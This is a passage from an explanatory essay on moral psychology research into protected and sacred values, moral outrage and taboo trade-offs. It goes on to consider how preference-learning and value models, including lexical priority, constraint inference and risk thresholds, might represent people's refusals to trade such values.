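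With Ritov and Baron's questions, students with more protected values would accept less harm to prevent a larger one (a correlation of −0.57). With the list of figures, they would accept more (+0.38). Bartels and Medin think that asking for a limit focuses people's attention on whether to act at all, while a list of figures implies that some trade is acceptable and draws attention to how much good it does. They compare this to a family heirloom that the owner is reluctant to sell at any price. If the owner does decide to sell, respect for the heirloom may require getting the best price.

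The result has two weaknesses. Baron pointed out to Bartels and Medin that someone who says yes to all five figures may just prefer acting, and be as indifferent to quantity as someone who says no to all five. Baron and Ritov also failed to replicate the reversal in an online experiment, according to Iliev and colleagues, and the reason is unknown.

Other evidence suggests that the wording matters, though. Iliev and colleagues describe experiments that asked either whether one harmful act is less wrong than two, or whether two are worse than one. Logically, the answers should match. Among people with protected values, 38% of answers to the "less wrong" question showed that quantity mattered, but 84% of answers to the "worse" question did. On the "worse" question, they even appeared more sensitive to quantity than people without protected values (74%).

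Bartels (2008) found a similar effect by changing what people could compare. In the scenario, one official gives a vaccine that kills 480 children, and another withholds it and lets 600 die of the disease. When people judged only one decision, their moral rules affected whether they approved of doing harm. When they saw both decisions together, the total harm affected their judgments, but the difference between doing and allowing harm did not. Iliev and colleagues report that people with and without protected values strongly preferred giving the vaccine.

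Insensitivity to quantity also occurs without protected values. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, studied it in 11 experiments on what people would pay for public goods. People often value two such goods together at less than the sum of their separate values. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, suggests that people often judge how important a good is and ignore how much of it is on offer. Even a purely instrumental objection can be insensitive to quantity. Someone who thinks that the first legal kidney sale would lead to thousands more may consider one sale as bad as a hundred. So a learner should not take indifference to numbers as a sign that someone objects to an act for its own sake.

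### Real money and brain scans

Nobody in these experiments had to give anything up. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) tried to raise the stakes by offering 43 adults money to sign statements that contradicted their values. They first chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs, on questions ranging from whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi to whether they would kill an innocent person. For each choice, they could then name a price from $1 to $100 for switching to the opposite statement, or refuse to sell. A roll of dice set the offer for each statement, and the sale went through if the offer was higher than the price. At the end, participants signed a list that included the statements they had switched to.

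On average, participants offered to sell 59% of their answers, and most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal. Berns and colleagues classed the answers that a person refused to sell as sacred. The money was real, but each participant received the average over all 62 items, so even the highest possible offer of $100 for an answer added only about $1.60 to their pay. Refusing to disown a belief in God for $1.60 doesn't show that someone would refuse any amount. On the other hand, signing didn't commit anyone to do anything, so the frequency of refusals is notable.

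Participants were more willing to sell in the auction than they had said they would be in an earlier hypothetical question. But the hypothetical question was about a real change, such as giving up belief in God for life, and the auction required only a signature, so the difference may not mean that people exaggerate their commitments until they are offered actual money.

Thirty-two of the participants were in a brain scanner when they first read the statements, before they knew about the auction. Six to 14 months later, 28 of them chose between the statements again and said whether each choice was a matter of right and wrong, costs and benefits, or neither. They chose "right and wrong" for 73% of the answers they had refused to sell and 28% of those they had offered for sale. They repeated 96% of the answers they had refused to sell, although nobody asked whether they would still refuse to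 sell them.

Berns and colleagues used these reasons to find which brain regions were more active in each kind of choice. The left temporoparietal junction, which is linked to judgments of right and wrong, responded more to sacred statements, as did part of the left prefrontal cortex that earlier studies had linked to recalling rules. Parietal areas linked to costs and benefits responded more to statements that people later put up for sale. The prefrontal result remained after the researchers excluded statements about illegal acts, so participants were not just recalling the law.

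Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules rather than by weighing costs and benefits. That supports Baron and Spranca's theory, but it doesn't show that the values are terminal. Someone who refuses ever to commit terrorism because she thinks people misjudge when it is justified also has a rule to recall. She may have weighed the consequences when she adopted the rule years ago, and a scan of her brain as she reads a statement would not show why she adopted it.

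### What a refusal tells a learner

Baron and Leshner are right to call protected values "strong opinions", but their conclusion that these are "weakly held" goes further than the evidence. In the fourth experiment, two thirds of the protected answers they challenged survived. In the wheat experiment, people with protected values still said no in 57% of cases when the benefit was certain and the risk was 1 in 10 million. Baron and Leshner themselves add that a value may still be strong if only a large benefit can overcome it. Iliev and colleagues give the example of students who say they wouldn't sell their wedding ring for well over its market price. The students would probably sell it to pay for a spouse's kidney transplant, but that hardly shows that the ring means little to them.

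Another possibility is that the tests mostly measure how people respond to hypothetical questions. The effects of wording support this, and so does the effect of question order in Baron and Leshner's seventh experiment. People accepted actions that went against their protected values 36% of the time if they rated the actions first, but only 18% if they had already answered questions about their values. People who had just said "never" may have wanted to be consistent. Also, most participants in these studies were students with little at stake. As Iliev and colleagues point out, a student and a Greenpeace activist can give the same answer about old-growth forests and behave very differently.

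Both explanations are probably partly right. People seem to say "never" more often than they mean it, since they make exceptions when a question brings one to mind. But the point at which they accept a trade-off depends so much on the question that a figure from one question format is a poor measure of how much they care.

With that caution, if someone refuses a sacrifice at one risk but accepts it at a lower one, their answers can bound how much they value what might be lost. Suppose they approve the wheat, whose benefit is certain, at a 1 in 100,000 risk of an extinction but reject it at 1 in 1,000. If they believe these odds and weigh harms in proportion to them, the extinction must be between 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad for them as the benefit is good. But someone who treats 1 in 100,000 as zero would give the same answers even if they would never knowingly cause an extinction. To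 distinguish the two, a learner could ask about a policy of approving 100,000 crops at the lower risk, which would cause about one extinction on average. Baron and Leshner suggest measuring trade-offs on small harms and extrapolating to large ones in this way, but they don't know whether people would accept the result.

If a person refuses every offer, the learner has only a lower limit on the benefit it would take to change their mind. The person might accept a larger benefit, or might doubt the stated odds, as Royzman's students doubted that Julie and Mark had done no harm. Even a refusal that no benefit could change might come from an instrumental belief that one exception would lead to worse ones.

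Which part of the choice the learner varies also matters. Ann and Ben, the two opponents of kidney payments, respond identically to extra transplants but differently to a lower risk of exploitation. Ann accepts the plan once she thinks the risk is below 50%, but Ben still scores it at −2 when the risk is zero. Both are willing to trade, since Ben would accept payments with no risk of exploitation if the benefit were above +7. But a learner that tested them only by lowering the risk might wrongly conclude that Ben has a protected value and Ann does not.

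## What moral outrage does and does not reveal

People who say they would never trade a value often get angry at anyone who does, as Baron and Spranca predicted. But people can also get angry about something they oppose only for its consequences, so a learner can't use anger in place of the information test. Suppose a minister approves payment for kidneys. Ben may be furious because he thinks the sale is wrong in itself, while Ann may be just as furious because she thinks the minister is letting clinics exploit the poor. A good study showing that the poor aren't being exploited would calm Ann down.

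*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defined moral outrage as anger and contempt towards someone who violates a protected value or considers trading it off, together with harsh judgments of that person's character and a wish to punish them. The wish to punish can extend to people who let the offender off.

### The hospital administrator

In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator who must decide whether a five-year-old called Johnny gets a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old needs it too. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he found it very difficult and thought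 about it for a long time. The researchers combined several ratings of the decision, such as how immoral and how disgusting it was, into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

| Version | Johnny saved | Johnny not saved | Easy decision | Difficult decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo (Johnny or $1 million) | 2.45 | 5.41 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic (Johnny or another boy) | 3.72 | 3.81 | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Robert caused the most outrage when he kept the hospital's money instead of saving the boy. That doesn't by itself show that people object to comparing a child's life with money. In the tragic version, one boy lives whatever Robert does, so someone who cared only about the number of children saved would also be angrier when he kept the money.

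The effect of deliberation is more informative. When Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money, outrage was 1.51, the lowest in the experiment. When he made the same choice after a long struggle, it was about 3.4, although Johnny got his liver either way. In the tragic version, where Robert chose between two children, a long struggle made people less angry. Tetlock and colleagues think participants saw long thought about two children as respect for both, but were suspicious of anyone who thought that long about a child's worth in dollars. If so, outrage partly tracks a community's rule about what people may compare, as well as the worth of what is lost.

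Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, trace such rules to the ways people organise their relationships, using prices for some and sharing, rank or equal turns for others. People object when someone applies prices to a relationship that their culture organises in another way. On this view, a mother who works out how much money she would take for her child has failed as a mother, even if she then turns the money down. Cultures differ over which comparisons are taboo.

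Yet anger at Robert's hesitation could also rest on a prediction. An administrator who struggles to choose a boy over new equipment may choose the equipment next time. Participants who were angry for that reason might have forgiven him if they had known he always saves the child in the end.

### Libertarians and socialists

Tetlock and colleagues also recruited students from campus political groups and identified 90 with consistent views. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, transplant organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Their outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Tetlock also used organs and adoption in his study of which objections persist after reassurance.

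The taboo purchases outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists, but libertarians hardly reacted. Socialists were also more offended than everyone else by the ordinary purchases, and liberals were more bothered than conservatives by paying doctors and lawyers.

Only 12 students counted as libertarians, which required rejecting state interference in abortion, marijuana use and consensual sex. People who pass that test are unlikely to object to prostitution, which was one of the nine taboo purchases. The groups also disagree about facts. Libertarians tend to think that a voluntary sale leaves both sides better off, while Marxists tend to think that many sales exploit the weaker side. The difference in outrage may therefore come partly from a difference in beliefs, like the one between Ann and Ben about exploitation. Libertarians also expressed anger in their written comments, directed at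 busybodies who invent injuries to third parties to justify regulation.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating beliefs from values. In it, 199 students read about an insurance executive setting prices in towns with high and low rates of fires and break-ins. Liberals were most opposed to charging more in the risky towns when they read that the people there were mostly Black. They also agreed more than other students that the company should not use the statistics whether or not they were true, but they were no more likely to deny that the statistics were accurate. So disbelief in the statistics does not seem to explain their objection. Direct questions about the statistics were needed to learn this, because the students' anger would have looked the same if they had thought the statistics were false.

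### Moral cleansing

Tetlock and colleagues expected people to feel tainted by merely thinking about a taboo trade-off and to make up for it by reaffirming the value, which they called moral cleansing. To test this, they asked the politically active students how willing they would be to help defeat a fictitious ballot measure that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half of the students answered before judging the taboo purchases and half afterwards. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 4.4 out of 7 for those who answered before and 5.6 for those who answered afterwards. The order made no difference to libertarians, who liked the idea of selling adoption rights, or to socialists, who were strongly against it from the start.

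Similarly, people in the hospital study who read the taboo version were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than people who read the tragic one (4.88 against 4.06). They were most willing when Robert had struggled with the taboo choice (5.33).

If volunteers were trying to remove a feeling of contamination, cleansing might indicate a terminal value. But Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the questions may instead have changed what people believed. A list of taboo purchases may have persuaded students that baby markets were gaining support, and the story about Johnny may have persuaded readers that hospitals needed more organs. Someone with a purely instrumental objection to baby markets would also volunteer if they thought the threat had grown. The two experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

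### Offers that make people angrier

The students were judging imaginary sales that would never affect them. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) studied people in a real dispute: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers counted an issue as a sacred value for those who would not compromise on it however much their people gained. By this test, land was a sacred value for 46% of the settlers, and the right of return was one for around 80% of the refugees.

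Each participant responded to one of three hypothetical peace deals. These are two of the sets:

| Deal | Palestinian students | Israeli settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel, and there are two states | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| With a material benefit | Israel also pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
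| With a symbolic concession | Israel also recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return |

Adding a material benefit to the deal reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people without a sacred value, but increased both among people with one. In some sets, the benefit was a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, and people with sacred values still reacted worse than they did to the basic deal.

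Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among Palestinian students, and the odds of intense support for violence by about three quarters among settlers.

One instrumental explanation is that an apology made peace seem more likely to last. Ginges and colleagues checked this and found that the concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully and successfully. This is fairly good evidence that people cared about the recognition itself, or about both sides giving something up.

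The settlers' outrage is much weaker evidence that they valued the land for its own sake. A settler who thinks that every withdrawal leads to more attacks could also refuse every compromise and see $1 billion a year as a bribe to accept the danger.

The results also call for caution because the deals were hypothetical and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. Scott Atran, one of the researchers, writes in a 2018 Library of Social Science article that material offers can also backfire in work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review, still warns that buying off committed fighters could backfire. Both publications come from the same line of research, so neither is an independent replication.

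If the effect is real, it is a problem for trade-off tests, because a higher offer made people more opposed to the deal. A learner given only responses to the version with money would overestimate how much people disliked the basic deal. A learner given responses to both versions might infer that people disliked money, although they would presumably welcome it in a deal that did not involve a sacred value.

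### Outrage with an audience

People express outrage partly for an audience, so how much they express also depends on who is watching and what those people reward. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained a program to recognise outrage in tweets and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When someone's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. People in politically extreme networks also expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict.

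These patterns don't prove that likes cause outrage, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants scrolled through a feed of 12 tweets, then repeatedly chose which of two tweets to post, trying to get as many likes as possible. Those who had seen a mostly outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet on their first choice, by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen a neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet. When outraged tweets earned more likes, both groups posted more of them as they went on.

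The participants were trying to get likes, so they may not have felt any angrier, and Brady and colleagues stress that they measured only expression. The difference between felt and expressed outrage matters when learning values from what people post. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people on Twitter how outraged they felt about messages they had just written. Readers thought the writers were angrier than the writers said they were. A reward model trained on readers' judgments of outrage would probably learn the same exaggeration.

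Anonymity doesn't fully solve the problem. *Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019) reports seven experiments in which 8,440 people rated their outrage at a stranger who had refused to share 30 cents. Some participants also had the chance to share their own money with someone else. Those without that chance reported more outrage (35 out of 100, against 30), although the offence was the same and nobody could identify them. The effect was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Jordan and Rand think that people behave by habit as if others were watching, and that anger at selfishness is a way to look trustworthy that is less useful to someone who can show generosity directly. Alternatively, people who had just kept their own money may have felt hypocritical condemning a stranger for it, but the paper reports some evidence that this is not the whole explanation.

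An audience can also affect what people do. Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, invited Americans to sign real petitions, such as one to fire a professor over racist tweets. Among Democrats, 30% signed when a strong supporter of their own party would see their decision, compared with 19% when nobody would. Among Republicans, who had a different petition, the figures were 25% and 15%. When the observer was less partisan, the increases were only four or five percentage points and not clearly significant.

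Before deciding whether to sign, participants could read articles that defended the target. The partisan observer increased the share who signed without opening any articles, from 10% to 16% of Democrats and from 12% to 20% of Republicans. Such signatures are poor evidence of informed preferences. But more people opened the articles when the observer could also see whether they did, because they expected opening them to make them look good. Other experiments in the paper suggest they were right.

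Other studies mostly point the same way. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) found that people paid more to punish when someone was watching, although being watched increased helping more than punishment. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analyzed 532,197 comments on online petitions and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than people who stayed anonymous. However, the most committed people may simply be the most willing to give their names. *Punitive but Discerning* (2024) reports from eight studies that concern for reputation can lead people to punish when it isn't clear that the target deserves it, though they remain sensitive to how strong the case is. Outrage therefore reflects both how bad people think an act is and who their audience is.

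Strong outrage does not mean that someone's position is fixed. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019) studied supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda. Participants rated their willingness to fight and die for various values, then saw lower ratings from their peers. They were more outraged by these ratings when the value was sacred. Yet they lowered their own ratings afterwards, and the study found no significant difference in the size of this change between sacred and other values.

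### Refusals and protest answers

Putting a price on a protected value is a taboo trade-off, and many people refuse to make it. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, gave 248 people short proposals, such as a fishing method that would lower the price of fish but kill more dolphins. They asked anyone who disliked a proposal for the smallest saving that would make them approve of it. Some left the answer blank, some wrote zero and some asked for as much as $10 billion. One person wrote, "You could not pay me to increase dolphin deaths."

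Lichtenstein and colleagues counted an answer as a protest if it was zero, an impossibly large sum, or a blank from someone who said that no payment would be enough or that it was wrong to put a dollar value on the matter. Protests made up 46% of all answers to the 18 objectionable proposals, compared with 12% of answers to four neutral ones. On the objectionable proposals, 87% of blanks were protests, so a blank does not necessarily mean that the person was confused.

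Even the sums people did name were poor measures of value. In a second experiment, students wanted an average of $273 a year in tax savings before they would let animal shelters sell unwanted puppies and kittens to laboratories. Lichtenstein and colleagues think even $1 per household would be an unrealistically high saving. Students who had to remember a seven-digit number while they answered asked for about 40% less than the others, which is hard to explain if the sums were prices. Among students who named absurdly large sums, those who wrote larger ones, such as $1 million rather than $100,000, tended to disapprove more strongly. These students seem to have used the dollar figure to express how strongly they felt.

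Lichtenstein and colleagues had hoped to distinguish taboo proposals from ones that people merely disliked, but their six measures of disapproval were almost perfectly correlated. Strong disapproval also did not show that an objection was terminal. The most unpopular proposal was a car company's plan to leave a dangerous defect unrepaired because the repairs would cost too much for the few lives they would save. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's agreement that this was morally wrong averaged 4.44, as did their agreement that it would have bad consequences in the future.

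The usual way of collecting preferences has no place for a protest, because a rater has to pick one of two options. Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether $20,000 or $60,000 is a better payment for a kidney. Forty of them object to any payment, and 45 of the other 60 prefer $60,000. What the Bradley-Terry model learns depends on how the developer handles the 40:

| Treatment of the 40 objectors | Share choosing $60,000 | Score of $60,000 minus score of $20,000 |
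|---|---|---|
| The developer drops their answers | 75% | +1.1 |
| They have to choose, and pick at random | 65% | +0.6 |
| They have to choose, and all pick the smaller payment | 45% | −0.2 |

The objectors can reverse the result, but none of the three scores shows that they exist. Adding a ban on payment as a third option would show that they prefer the ban, but not whether they thought the question itself was improper.

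A better form would let raters decline to choose and would ask them why. They might object to both options, think it wrong to compare them, find the question confusing or not believe the description. These answers would not settle whether an objection is terminal, but the developer could use them to decide who gets an information test. The social research suggests collecting the answers in private and not showing raters what others said.

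Question order also matters. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, liberals and conservatives were more eager to fight the sale of adoption rights after considering a list of taboo purchases, so questions about prices should come last.

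## How a value model can represent a refusal to trade

Suppose raters can decline to answer, and one of them refuses every offer to break a commitment. The developer still has to store that refusal in a form a system can act on. The simplest way is to give breaking the commitment a large negative score.

A score of this kind always implies a price. Suppose the model adds up its scores, breaking the commitment subtracts 10 units, and each dollar adds 0.001. Breaking it for $10,000 then scores zero, the same as keeping it. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the person will accept $9,000 about 27% of the time and $12,000 about 88% of the time, and a system that always picks the higher-scoring option will break the commitment for $10,001. Raising the penalty to 10,000 units only raises the price to $10 million.

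A value model can avoid putting a price on a commitment by letting the value of benefits level off. Suppose breaking the commitment loses 10 units of value, and the value of money levels off at 8 units. No sum would then justify breaking the commitment, but a sum worth more than 5 units would justify a 50% chance of breaking it, because the expected loss is only 5.

Levelling off is also hard to defend when the benefits go to different people. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith considers a scale on which one person's headache counts as 1 unit of harm, a second person's as half a unit, a third's as a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so a death that counts as 2 units outweighs any number of headaches. But the tenth person's headache counts for about a five-hundredth of the first person's, even though it hurts just as much.

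### Refusals give only a minimum price

Now suppose the person turns down $1 million, which is worth 1,000 units. A penalty of 1,007 units makes that refusal 99.9% likely and implies a price of $1,007,000. A penalty of a million units makes it practically certain and implies a price of $1 billion. Even if the person refuses the same offer 100 times, the smaller penalty gives that record a 91% probability and the larger one close to 100%, so the data hardly favour either. An infinite penalty fits just as well. Refusals of bigger offers would raise the smallest penalty that fits, but any dataset has a biggest offer, so some finite penalty will always fit.

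If someone refuses a trade every time, a larger penalty always fits their choices slightly better, so a program searching for the best fit never reaches a finite number. Developers can stop the search by adding a preference for small scores, but that preference then determines the size of the penalty.

The choice between a finite penalty and a ban matters when circumstances change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a traveller who could earn 10 points by taking the shortest route but always takes a detour worth 9. A ban on some place along the short route would explain this, and so would a 1.5-point penalty for passing through it. If the detour's value falls to 8, a system that learned the ban still takes the detour, while one that learned the penalty takes the short route for a total of 8.5.

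### Lexical priority

Lexical priority is a ranking in which no amount of a lower good makes up for any loss of a higher one. A model can represent it by giving each option two numbers, the first for the higher good and the second for the lower. It ranks options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. An option scored (−1, 1,000,000) therefore ranks below one scored (0, 0).

A single number can sometimes represent a refusal to trade. If people either keep a commitment or break it, and no benefit is worth more than 1,000 units, a penalty of 1,001 for breaking it ranks all certain outcomes correctly. But a single number can't represent the ranking if the higher and lower goods both vary continuously. Each level of the higher good would need its own interval on the number line, because the lower good still ranks the options within that level, and the intervals couldn't overlap.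 Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more levels than fractions, so the intervals can't all fit.

Risk causes a separate difficulty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that the expected value of a single utility function can represent someone's preferences between gambles exactly when those preferences meet four conditions. Lexical priority violates one of them, continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. Let A be receiving $1 million with the commitment intact, B be nothing happening, and C be a broken commitment. Under continuity, the person would accept some chance of breaking the commitment for the million, but a person with lexical priorities wouldn't.

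Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that people who meet the other three conditions still maximize expected utility, but their utility is a list of numbers compared in order. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a case where two numbers are enough, in which one outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. The first number then depends only on the probability of that outcome, and the second on how good the other outcomes are.

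They also prove that a system with lexical rewards has a fixed best policy that works from any starting point, as systems with ordinary rewards do. If developers instead limit the average amount of harm, the best policy may depend on the starting point and may require the system to sometimes act at random.

To use lexical priority, a learner has to know which values belong in the first number. A refusal shows only that any price the person would accept is above the offer, so the learner has to either believe people who say "never" or assume which values belong there. Lexical priority also uses the second number only when two options tie exactly on the first, and estimates rarely tie. If two options differ in estimated risk by one in a billion, the second number is ignored, even if the difference is only an error.

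Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that good policies for such systems remain hard to compute. They cite an earlier algorithm that allows a small trade by letting each goal fall slightly short of its best level. They add that goals nobody can trade off may be uncommon in practice.

### Inferring rules from what people pass up

A learner can also infer a ban from behaviour, as in the example of the detour. It works out the best course of action for someone with known rewards and no rules. If the expert does something else, the learner assumes that part of the better course is forbidden. It repeats this until the best course still allowed matches what the expert did.

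Earlier methods for learning unknown rules often had to try out forbidden actions or use records of people doing them. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that does neither. It uses only examples of an expert following the rules, and learns from them how actions change the situation. It then simulates similar behaviour that would earn a higher reward, and treats the expert's not choosing that behaviour as evidence of a rule against it. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered the rules better than existing methods that learn from fixed records.

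Suppose the director of a transplant clinic, in a country where paying donors is legal, could earn the clinic more money by paying them but never does. The learner would infer that payment is off limits for her. But she may wrongly believe that payment would drive away volunteers and lose the clinic money. In that case, the learner would have represented a mistaken forecast as a prohibition. This is worse than giving payment a low score, because no later benefit could outweigh a prohibition.

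The learner therefore needs to know what the expert wants and believes. Most of these methods assume that the rewards are known because, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes, many combinations of rewards and rules produce the same behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which someone may pick the second of two options at most three quarters of the time. If they are already at that limit, liking the second option more would not change their behaviour.

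Different sets of rules can also explain the same behaviour, and learning algorithms usually select the smallest set. That is sensible for robots, but it misses any rule that has never made the person give something up. Someone who would refuse any sum for a kidney, but has never had an offer, has done nothing that would reveal the refusal.

Many of the constraints in this research aren't absolute. Liu and colleagues call a constraint soft if it limits violations only on average, so serious violations are acceptable if they are rare enough. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) gives each violation a finite penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

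*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains one model to score a chatbot's helpfulness and another to score its harm. It then makes the chatbot as helpful as possible within a limit on harm, and tests with high statistical confidence whether the chatbot stays within that limit. Extra helpfulness can't offset harm beyond the limit, but the developers choose the limit, and below it training may still increase harm to make the chatbot more helpful.

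### The problem of risk

Almost everything people do carries some chance of breaking a commitment such as "never cause a death". If a death counts as an infinite loss, so does a one-in-a-billion chance of it, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity.

In Smith's example, a doctor has a patient who will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but each could cause a fatal reaction. The table shows what three models recommend in this case and two others. The last model uses lexical priority but ignores risks below 1 in 5 million.

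| Choice | Infinite loss | Lexical priority | Lexical priority, ignoring tiny risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines with a 20%, 1% or 1 in 10 million risk of death | All equally bad | The third medicine | The third medicine |
| A drive to buy painkillers with a 1 in 10 million risk of death, or a friend's headache | The headache | The headache | The drive is acceptable |
| A painkiller from a pile of 10 million pills, one of them poisoned, or a friend's headache | The headache | The headache | The pill is acceptable |

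Lexical priority gives the right choice between the medicines, but it forbids the drive no matter how many headaches the painkillers would cure. People with protected values often accept tiny risks to those values, as the wheat experiment found, so neither of the first two models describes these people well.

One remedy is to ignore tiny risks, and *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. But the result can depend on how the model divides up the outcomes. If it lists a separate outcome for each pill in the pile, every outcome has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the model ignores all of them. Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes instead of merely improbable ones, but a learner would then have to learn what people consider normal.

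In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes two commanders who want to test identical missiles and ignore any risk below 0.3%. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's would hit a building with 100 people, so he is not permitted to fire. Doris's has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 people and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101. She ignores both risks because each is below 0.3%, and she fires, although the danger is the same.

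*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes rounding the expected harm instead of the probability. Both tests have 0.4 expected deaths, so this method treats them the same.

Rounding small risks to zero can still be inconsistent, as another of Barrington's examples shows. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers holds a bullet. If that chamber is next, pulling the trigger would kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, it would only frighten her. Whichever chamber is next, Ronnie should not pull the trigger. Yet if the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, he should pull it for the chance of saving many people. No ranking by expected scores can reproduce this pattern, even if each option gets several scores.

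Small risks also add up. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that any risk threshold has paradoxical results when people combine acts. With a threshold of 1%, two independent acts that each carry a 0.9% risk are both permissible, but doing both carries a risk of about 1.8%, which is forbidden. An absolute rule against punishing the innocent has the same problem. However cautious juries are, a country that holds millions of trials will almost certainly convict some innocent people.

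Huemer considers two ways to repair the threshold:

- Each person could add up all the risks they have taken. But then a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent would need stronger evidence in the next trial than a new juror would.
- The threshold could apply to the risk for each possible victim. Suppose it is 10%, and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or let a computer pick one of ten cities and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the first and allows the second, because each city has only a 10% chance of being picked.

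Barrington suggests rounding more finely as an agent takes more risks, which has much the same drawback as Huemer's first repair. Finer rounding would matter for AI systems because they make so many decisions. A system that ignored risks below 1 in 100,000 and took a risk just under that a million times a day would break the commitment about ten times a day.

Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the reason applies. This avoids the paradoxes, but it again means that a large enough benefit would justify the trade, although the benefit would have to be extreme if the weight is large. A large finite penalty probably predicts most people's choices better than an infinite one. A developer could also store the largest offer the person has refused and have the system ask before accepting a larger one.

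### When people disagree

Infinite values cause further trouble when a model combines many people's views. Baron and Leshner point out that if one person in a survey puts an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite whatever values the others give. Likewise, if 999 people score a scheme to pay kidney donors at +3 and one person scores it at minus infinity, the scheme loses.

Suppose another person thinks it is infinitely bad to let patients die when payment could save them. The scheme and the ban then both score minus infinity, so the model can't rank them. Iliev and colleagues note that one person with two such values would have the same problem.

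A learner's own uncertainty has a similar effect. If refusals can't show whether a penalty is infinite, a cautious learner might assign a 1% chance that it is, which makes the expected penalty infinite. Very large finite values can also dominate a decision despite their low probability. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes a firefighting robot that gives very little credence to a duty-based moral theory. Because the theory assigns such large values, it alone determines what the robot does, although the vast majority of its stakeholders favour utilitarianism.

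Lexical priority at least gives an answer when two people are opposed. If the first number counts how many people's commitments an option breaks, the scheme and the ban tie at one each, and the second number decides. A small difference in paperwork could then decide the outcome, which would appal both people. And if only one person has a commitment at stake, it still outweighs everyone else's ordinary interests.

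Another possibility is to fit separate models to separate groups. Pooled comparisons can hide people with protected values altogether. Consider two populations choosing between the scheme and a ban that scores 0:

| Population | Votes for the scheme | Average score of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores it +0.4 | 60% | +0.4 |
| 68% score it +2 and 32% score it −20 | 60% | −5 |

If each vote comes from a random member of the population, the votes look the same, but the averages have opposite signs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, with two or more types of people, a learner can't determine the ranking by average reward without information about who gave each answer.

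Collecting several answers from each person would separate these groups, because members of the second would almost always vote no. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether people disagree in forced choices because they differ in lasting ways, because neither option fits their answer, or both. It also examines when the data can show which explanation is right.

Separate models work well for personal assistants, since each assistant can follow its own user's commitments. But a country can have only one law on paying kidney donors, so someone still has to decide how much weight each group gets. Grouping people by their votes would also put Ann and Ben together, because both reject the plan 95% of the time.

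### Protection without a reason

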